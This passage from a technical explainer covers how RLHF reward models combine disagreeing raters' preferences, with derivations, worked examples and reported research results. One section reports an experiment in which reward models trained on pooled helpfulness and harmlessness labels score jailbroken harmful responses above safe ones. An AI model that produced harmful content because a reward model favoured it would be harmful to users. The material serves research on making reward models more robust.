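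The five-group test also does not show that the reward model would suit people outside the pool, since OpenAI had hired and instructed all five groups in the same way. The held-out raters in the table were a little further removed. They came from the same two companies but had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters, who preferred the largest InstructGPT 85% of the time. That is reassuring, but the comparison was easy, because people with quite different tastes could agree that a model which follows instructions is better than one that often does not. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

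### A seventy–thirty vote

Suppose the reward model predicts exactly how this pool of raters would vote, and 70% of them prefer response A to response B. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85. As in the earlier 30-to-10 example, a small $\beta$ turns this majority into a near-certainty. From an even start, the best policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \Big(\frac{7}{3}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

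The table gives the odds for three sizes of majority and three values of $\beta$, the last of which is the one InstructGPT used.

| Raters preferring A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 23,000 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |

At InstructGPT's setting, even a 51% majority becomes an 88% chance of A. The actual model would not have reached these odds, because training stops long before the exact solution and InstructGPT's objective had an extra term that kept the policy good at predicting ordinary text. The starting point also matters, as the earlier bribe example showed. But the formula shows which way training pushes, and a more accurate reward model would not change that direction.

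Ouyang and colleagues chose the small $\beta$ after trying a range of values. People rated the resulting models highest when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02. Results were poor with no penalty and with a penalty of 2.

If users divide 70 to 30 like the raters, a policy that always writes A gives 70% of them the answer they prefer. A policy that copies the vote, writing A 70% of the time regardless of who is asking, gives only 58% of them what they prefer ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). Always writing A is the best a policy can do if it cannot tell users apart and both sides care equally. The other 30% lose out because neither the reward model nor the policy has any information about which users they are.

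This calculation assumed that the reward model gets the split right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair. People disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. HelpSteer2's original release had left out the examples with the most disagreement.

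Developers with several labels per pair often keep only the majority's choice, which removes any record of disagreement before training begins. A 70–30 vote and a unanimous one both become a record that A won, and the loss always keeps falling as the reward model raises A's score further above B's. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on combined labels and on all the individual ones. In one comparison, they trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on a winner and by 1.22 when they disagreed. The difference was 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, so it was no smaller for the most divisive pairs than for disputed pairs overall.

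Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every individual label still treated contested pairs much like agreed ones, although this training should help by giving the Bradley-Terry loss the true proportions. On MultiPref, using all the labels made the model less decisive even where raters agreed. On those pairs, it gave the response it scored higher an average 67% chance of being preferred, compared with 79% after training on combined labels. A 67% chance corresponds to a reward gap of 0.71, less than the 0.85 that corresponds to a 70–30 vote. The model seems to have learned that raters often disagree without learning which pairs they disagree about.

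Developers can reduce this reward-model error. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response, and these distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than ordinary reward models did. On a standard measure, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, they scored 0.16 higher. Developers would still have to decide how the policy should handle a contested pair, for example by asking the user what they meant.

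### What the disagreement consists of

Whether the 30% deserve any weight depends on why they chose B. Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and found that the most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, raters disagreed over a 356-word reply and a 53-word reply to someone who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting and vague prompts were also common causes. Errors in the responses, which some raters may miss or take less seriously than others, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than rater mistakes.

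The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters to judge the same pairs again. A rater who chose the short answer may like short answers, or may have had no preference and just picked one.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this second possibility is common. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety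 systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two prompts had equivalent meanings, a rater's scores for them differed by more than 30 points in about one in six cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such instability skewed ratings in one direction, so a large pool would not average it out as it would pure noise. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters judged the prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

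That figure shows how much can depend on which raters developers count, but not that the filtered verdicts were better, since a person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. Raters who give high scores also have less room to vary, which could account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their harm results also come from scores for single prompts, and they accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier, especially when one is clearly better.

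Raters can also disagree because a question has more than one good answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya did so in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. The researchers asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to locally relevant prompts. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, without having to choose the best one. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

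Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have produced the same result, which is close to the 79% observed. The figure therefore shows that people readily accept several answers when the format allows it, but only the participants' written reasons can show that the answers reflected different cultural or historical viewpoints. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. An ordinary reward model would still score the second-best answer, possibly close to the winner, and that answer becomes rare mainly when the policy is later optimised.

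Asking people the same question twice can expose unstable answers, but not differences in how they interpret the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values even if they would agree once someone explained the word. Clearer instructions could resolve this disagreement, but not one between people who understand the question in the same way and want different things.

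### Whom the raters stand for

Coyne argues that developers must also decide what a rater's judgement is for, and describes three possible roles. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to examine. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the people the system affects, so that their decision counts even when the developers disagree.

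The 70–30 vote means something different in each role. If raters stand in for the designers, the 30% have probably misjudged what the designers wanted, and a policy that ignores them is working as intended. If raters are evidence about a fact, following the majority can make sense, provided that each rater is right more often than not and their errors are independent. With 41 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if a question misleads most people and each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time. If raters are evidence about public opinion, the 70–30 split is the result, and developers should preserve it. If raters have authority, how much the minority's view should count is a question of fairness, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy.

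Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category, along with OpenAI's two earlier projects, because the researchers selected raters for agreement with themselves and settled the hard cases. That selection also made the raters less independent, so they could not easily have had authority as well. He also finds the design inconsistent in places. Asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise treats them as witnesses with knowledge of their own. Telling raters to make sure that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves unclear whether they should apply OpenAI's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree. All 19 raters who answered a survey about the work agreed that the instructions were clear, but they could still have understood them differently.

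His main recommendation is to separate the questions and choose a role for each, so that developers might consult experts about facts and a representative sample about what the public finds offensive. In a related suggestion, Ouyang and colleagues had written that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target when people disagree, and that if a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgements of raters from that group might deserve more weight. Such weighting requires knowing which rater made each comparison, and they had that information. But most comparisons had only one label, so they could not directly see where their raters disagreed.

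## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels pooled in one model

Raters can also give conflicting labels because developers asked them different questions. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected in 2022, each rater chose between two possible final replies from an AI assistant. For some conversations, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for others the less harmful one. If a user asks for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, a rater judging helpfulness would choose an article that lists the tools, while a rater judging harmlessness would choose a refusal. Neither label is a mistake, but if developers pool the labels without the instructions, the reward model has to fit opposite answers to what looks like the same question.

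In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing instruction "hidden context", their term for anything that affected a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context when developers pool labels anonymously. Lapses of attention and facts available to the rater but not to the reward model are also hidden context. The term is useful because one theorem describes what pooling does to all of them.

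### The ranking that pooling produces

Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of response $a$ in hidden context $z$, for example its value to rater $z$. The rater picks the response with the higher value, so the win rate $p(a,b)$ is the share of contexts in which $a$ beats $b$, with ties counting half. Because the reward model has no access to $z$, it can learn only these win rates, even from unlimited data.

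The theorem assumes that developers draw pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited comparisons, and use a reward model that can give each response any score at all. Under these conditions, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the $n$ responses by their average win rates, or Borda counts:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

The sum includes a comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as half a win and does not affect the order.

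The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one response's reward makes no difference, and differentiating gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$, and the right side is its actual number of wins. The fitted model therefore matches each response's total number of wins, but not necessarily the result of each pair. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

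Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The newer theorem drops that assumption, which matters because a mixed group of raters generally won't follow the formula.

Real reward models do not meet all the conditions for the Borda result. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the result needs unrestricted reward functions, but a neural network computes every score with the same weights, so correcting one score shifts others. The paper also proves that a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about them, because getting that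 pair wrong may improve the fit on the rest. That would be a reward-model error, whereas the examples below occur even when the fit is as good as the Borda result allows.

### Grant information for a minority of users

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that uses customer feedback to train an assistant for college applicants. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Using invented numbers, suppose 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the grant information and 20% gain 10. Including it then benefits users by an average of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. Yet a reply that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons with one that omits it. The fitted reward is therefore $\log 4$, or 1.39, lower for the reply with the grant information, and optimisation then widens the gap, as it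 did with InstructGPT's split votes.

A second form of the theorem explains what went wrong. A response's Borda count equals its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings. Percentiles don't show how much each student gains. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it can also be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

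They also give conditions under which the reward model's ranking does match average utility. Each response's value is its average over contexts plus a remainder that depends on the context. The rankings match if the remainders are independent across responses and follow the same distribution, provided that small differences between them can occur, as with normal or uniform noise. Lapses of attention plausibly meet these conditions, but lasting tastes often don't, because a rater's dislike of long replies affects the remainders for all of them. The grant example fails too, since users differ greatly over the grant information and not at all over its absence.

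No other way of processing the comparisons would solve the problem in general. Suppose half of the raters gain 3 from a response and half lose 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The response wins half its comparisons in both, but the average gain is 1 in one population and −1 in the other. An algorithm that sees only the choices must treat the two populations alike, and will be wrong about one of them. (Distortion is a measure of how much satisfaction this can cost in the worst case.)

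### A majority favourite in second place

A reward model does not always follow the majority, though the grant example might suggest that it does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a counterexample in which five people rank three colours. Three of them (60%) rank the colours A, B, C, and the other two (40%) rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
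|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats each rival 60% of the time, but B has the highest average win rate, so the reward model ranks B first. Solving the equation above gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, and C a reward 1.24 lower than A's. These rewards imply that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true rate is 40%, and beats C 82% of the time, when the true rate is 100%. The two errors cancel, so B's average is still the correct 70%.

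This complicates the check described in the first section, because combining raters into one score per response can produce a gap that looks like a reward-model error. Fresh raters would choose A over B by 60 to 40, against the reward model's prediction. More comparisons or a larger network would not remove this gap, because no set of single scores can reproduce all three win rates. To tell the two cases apart, developers would have to check whether the gap shrinks as they add data and capacity.

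The reward model can even rank another response above the one that most raters prefer and that has the highest average value. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters value the first response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second response, 90% of raters value it at 3 and the rest at 1, while everyone values the third at 2. The first response has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The second wins 40% of its comparisons with the first and 90% with the third, an average of 65%, so the reward model ranks it first.

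Putting B first in the colour example is defensible because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. But developers may not know they have made this choice. An and Du (2026) remark in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training objectives implement a voting rule "even when designers intend to remain agnostic" about how to combine preferences.

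The result also depends on which other responses the raters compared. Nobody ranks C first, but without C the reward model would put A ahead of B. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem from responses drawn uniformly to responses drawn from any distribution. A response's win rate is then how often raters prefer it, on average, to a random draw from that distribution. With the preferences in the table, A comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and B comes first if C makes up more.

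In language-model training, that share depends largely on how the model happens to phrase its responses. Suppose five of ten sampled responses express answer A, four express B and one expresses C, and A leads. If the model produces three more rewordings of C, C's share rises to 4 in 13 and B leads, although no rater has changed their mind. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is not robust to such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so that near-duplicates share their weight. The remedy depends on a good measure of how similar two responses are, which developers must choose themselves.

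If several raters judge each pair and developers clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice, the fitted model follows a different rule. It ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, A wins both of its contests and comes first. In the grant example, the information loses under either rule.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF agrees with the pairwise majority and ranks first any option that beats all the others. This seems to contradict the Borda theorem, but the two results are compatible if "majority" refers to the recorded labels. With one label per pair, that label is the whole vote, and if the labels contain no cycles, ranking by total wins reproduces all of them. The recorded majority may still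 differ from the population's, because if 60% of the population prefers A to B, a single randomly chosen rater will choose B 40% of the time.

### Reasons to misreport

Under a Borda count, voters can sometimes get a better result by lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that raters can too. In the colour example, A's supporters honestly rank B second, which helps B win. If just over a third of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first. Their false answers would concern only B and C, so checking the A–B comparisons would not reveal them.

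How much this matters depends on who the raters are. A contractor has little to gain from changing the policy and may lose the job if researchers notice odd labels. Customers who rate the product they use, as in the grant example, have a larger stake in the result. A rater who supplies one fortieth of the labels on every pair can move any win rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, which can reverse only a close ranking.

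Other ways of combining raters' preferences can be more exposed to manipulation by a single rater. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences, one aiming for high average satisfaction and the other for high satisfaction of the worst-off rater. Neither is strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. For the method based on average satisfaction, the paper constructs a case in which one strategic rater makes the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no rater cares about. The proofs do not cover the ordinary pooled fit, in which a rater can express a strong preference only by choosing one response over another.

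Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, or 2.5% for 40 raters. The proof relies on a voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options. As a compromise, they fit a separate reward for each rater and take the median of the fitted parameters, since one person's exaggeration moves a median less than a mean. Under further assumptions about the available policies and the data, this leaves raters little incentive to lie. The method requires developers to know which rater made each comparison and to have plenty of comparisons from each.

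### Reward models and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF to see how hidden context affects a real reward model. Most prompts in the dataset's harmlessness half came from people trying to provoke harmful replies, while most in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests. A reward model trained on both could therefore infer from the prompt which instruction the rater had followed. To hide the instruction, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite goal. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same goal as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time.

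They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. They used 187 prompts that had produced a safe response from either ChatGPT or Claude and a harmful, or jailbroken, one from the other. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the jailbroken response higher for 52.4% of the prompts. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, and the model trained on both did so for 25.1%.

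On ordinary prompts, a reward model trained on harmlessness alone did no better than guessing at identifying the reply raters had found more helpful. It was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the combined one.

The combined reward model can fail even if no rater makes a mistake. On a typical jailbreak prompt, the helpfulness labels favour one response and the harmlessness labels the other. When the votes split evenly, the ranking depends on how the two kinds of response do against everything else in the data. The experiment is good evidence that pooling two goals can make a reward model favour responses that one of the goals was meant to rule out. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had removed the clues in the prompts that would normally help a reward model tell the goals apart. They also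 didn't train a policy, so 25.1% is how often a reward model scored the wrong response higher, not how often a chatbot gave harmful answers.

If developers have recorded the instruction behind each label, they can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted a method that would also work without such a record, for example when raters had interpreted the same instructions differently.

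### Predicting a spread of scores

Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. In the simpler version, the reward model has two outputs, a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, which describe a normal distribution of the response's value across hidden contexts. If the rater chose $a$ over $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

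where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the quantity inside the logarithm is the predicted chance that $a$ wins. If $a$'s mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, that chance is 92%. With standard deviations of 2 it drops to 64%. A close vote can therefore mean either that two responses are about equally good or that people disagree widely about them, whereas an ordinary reward model can represent it only by a small gap. The other version, the categorical model, gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores and so can represent a response that people either love or hate.

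The spread reflects variation between contexts, so it should remain however much data the developers collect. The spread between the 2017 system's three networks, by contrast, mostly measured a shortage of data. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value equal to its position on a line from 0 to 1, except that above 0.8 a hidden coin toss either doubled the value or reduced it to zero. The average value keeps rising above 0.8, but the average win rate drops from about 0.9 to about 0.5. The ordinary reward model followed the win rate, as the theorem predicts, and the distributional model predicted a wide spread above 0.8.

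The spreads also give a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in value that comes from the responses themselves, and the rest comes from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. Hidden context therefore accounted for 11% of the variation for helpfulness, 23% for harmlessness and 47% for the pooled labels. The categorical model gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) in the same order. The measure thus detected the mixture without any record of the instructions, though a developer with only one dataset could not tell from 0.53 alone whether that was unusual.

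To reduce jailbreaks, the researchers ranked responses by the 1% quantile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, this quantile is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$, so a response loses points when its predicted scores vary widely. All the reward models in the table were trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

| Reward model | Ranked by | Jailbroken response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
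|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the quantile instead of the mean. With the mean, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one on jailbreaks. The quantile cut the categorical model's failures from 60 to 25 out of 187 (13.4%), compared with 47 for the ordinary model. This is a useful reduction, but the failure rate is still well above the 3.7% of the reward model trained on harmlessness alone.

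Using a low quantile is also a choice about whose preferences count, because it gives most weight to whichever context rates the response worst. That suits the stop-sign request, where the objection is that the response is harmful, but it makes the grant example worse. The 1% quantile is −1 for including the grant information and 0 for leaving it out, so the low-income students lose again even if the reward model has learned the distribution perfectly. The model also could not learn that distribution from the comparisons alone. Given a 20% win rate, the mean-and-variance model would assign the grant information a lower mean than the reply without it, even though the true average gain from including it is 1.2.

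### The missing scale

Later researchers have built on this idea. Zhang and colleagues' reward models predict the spread of scores and distinguished pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. One of them, a mean-and-variance model, learns to predict how all the raters' labels divide. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case of a distributional model where the difference between two scores always has the same spread.

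Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons do not determine the scale of the outputs in the mean-and-variance version. If one response has a mean of 1 and another a mean of 0, both with standard deviations of 1, the predicted chance that the first wins is 76%. Multiplying all four numbers by ten leaves that chance unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two models. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

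The flaw does not undermine the results above, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes neither $r^2$ nor the order of the low quantiles. But the flaw makes a predicted spread of 2 meaningless by itself, and spreads from two separately trained reward models are not comparable. It also affects policy training, since multiplying the rewards by ten makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to them.

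Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. They prove that the chances of passing the two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the lower and a 50% chance of passing the higher. Its mean and standard deviation are then both 1. If the chance of passing the lower threshold were 69%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

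People could supply these labels, but in the experiments they came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The thresholds therefore tie the spread to another model's assessment of quality. The extra labels also gave the new reward models information that the models they were compared with lacked, which may explain part of their advantage.

Among reward models trained on MultiPref, the ordinary one scored 71.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the plain mean-and-variance model scored 73.2%. The versions with threshold labels scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on another benchmark, PPE-P, one of these versions scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

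Fang and colleagues went further than the 2023 experiment by training policies. Those trained against the plain mean-and-variance model, or against an ordinary reward model fitted to majority votes, soon deteriorated, while those trained with threshold labels remained stable. In a separate test, they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, and lower quantiles gave better choices. A larger reward model, not people, judged the results of both tests. Because that model also gives each response a single number, a higher score does not show that the policy served users on both sides of a disagreement any better.

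## Users with opposed preferences

A reward model that predicts a spread of scores can show that users disagree about a response, but a policy that serves all of them still has to choose what to write. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average satisfaction users can lose when developers train such a policy on pooled comparisons. Other researchers keep each rater's comparisons separate so that the reward can differ between users. This can recover some of the loss, but it requires more data from each person and can preserve mistakes that pooling would average out.

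### What pooling can cost

In Gölz and colleagues' setting, each user $i$ gives every response $y$ a value $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1, and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(t\,(u_i(y_1)-u_i(y_2))\big).$$

The temperature $t$ sets how closely choices follow values. At $t = 5$, a user chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and a response worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 about 62% of the time.

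Distortion is the best average value any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average value the trained policy achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means users could have been twice as satisfied on average. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not reduce the loss.

In the earlier examples, people always chose the response they valued more, so strong and weak preferences looked identical. Here, people with strong preferences choose more consistently, so their choices partly reflect preference strength. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with its lead in value, the win rates would reveal the average values exactly. But the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows. At $t = 5$, a lead of 0.1 raises a response's chance of winning by 12 points above even, while a lead ten times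 as large raises it by 49 points, only four times as much.

The strong preferences of a small group can therefore cancel out the weak preferences of a large one. Suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. At $t = 5$, every response wins about half of its comparisons with every other, so the win rates can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average value is 0.2 and that of each other response is 0.08. With many responses to choose from, any method that uses only win rates will nearly always pick an ordinary one, which has 40% of the special response's average value.

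Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that, when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-t}}{1-e^{-t}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $t = 5$. If users choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, $t$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case.

### A policy that no rival beats

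RLHF cannot guarantee even this much. Without a KL penalty, it puts all of the policy's probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion in that case is above the unavoidable minimum but no higher than the square of that minimum.

| $t$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
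|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

When users' choices are very noisy, RLHF's distortion is close to the minimum possible. For large $t$, its distortion is somewhere between about $t$, which is twice the minimum, and the upper limit.

Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference model makes the worst case much worse, because RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $t$. The next table follows the construction in the proof, with numbers chosen for $t = 5$.

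| Response | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average value | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C, so the limit on movement keeps the policy from moving to C and leaves only A and B as options. A would win 71% of direct comparisons with B. Suppose also that C appears in the training comparisons about 150 times as often as A or B. The reward model then learns about A and B mainly from how often they beat C. B loses to C slightly less often than A does, because of the 3% who love B, so B gets the higher reward. The policy moves to B and delivers less than a sixth of the value that A would have.

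No assignment of one score per response fits all three win rates, so the reward model fits the common pairs more closely than the rare one. The policy then has to choose between the two responses in the rare pair.

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a model of how often people prefer one response to another, rather than a separate score for each response. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to write responses that people prefer to the other's. At the game's equilibrium, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival within the same distance of the reference model. In the example, those rivals can write only A or B, so the equilibrium policy writes A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the equilibrium policy writes each of the three some of the time.

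The proof that this achieves the lowest possible distortion is short. Write $U$ for average value. For any two policies, a pair of straight lines around the logistic curve gives

$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; t\,\big(L\,U(\pi_1) - \ell\,U(\pi_2)\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(t)-\frac12}{t}.$$

$L$ is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $t$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average value. With the Nash policy as $\pi_1$ and that best policy as $\pi_2$, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, so $U(\pi_2)/U(\pi_1)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the minimum above. For RLHF, the comparison with the best policy is indirect, because a response's reward depends on how it does against a random draw from the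 training comparisons. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to apply the inequality twice, which squares $L/\ell$.

Nash learning still uses pooled win rates, so it does not help a minority whose strong preferences do not show up in those rates. With only two possible responses, it favours the same one as RLHF, and in the Pell Grant example it would also leave out the grant information. It also keeps some of RLHF's sensitivity to the set of responses. Halpern and colleagues note that, without regularisation, exact copies of a response do not affect the equilibrium but near-copies can, however close they are.

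### Where the comparisons come from

The exponential loss requires a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF would do if the two matched. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (ICML 2026) shows that when developers sample comparisons from the reference model's own outputs, RLHF can produce a policy nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. When the sources differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

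The example with A, B and C shows why this assumption matters. If the compared responses come from the reference model, nearly all comparisons are between A and B. A wins 71% of these, so it gets the higher reward and the policy moves towards it. With the numbers in the table, the reward model ranks B above A only if C appears more than about 109 times as often as either A or B.

"Nearly as useful" must mean close to the best that comparisons allow, unless the favourable result depends on further conditions, such as a limit on how far the policy moves. It cannot mean a distortion close to 1 in every case, because the population with one special response produces the same even win rates when the comparisons come from the starting model, and no method can find the best response from those win rates.

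InstructGPT's raters ranked responses from the models that its developers were training, which is fairly close to the favourable case. A developer who uses a ready-made reward model is further from that case, because the raters behind it may have compared responses from a different model. Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy can also create a mismatch if the KL penalty still refers to the original model, although the new comparisons correct other errors.

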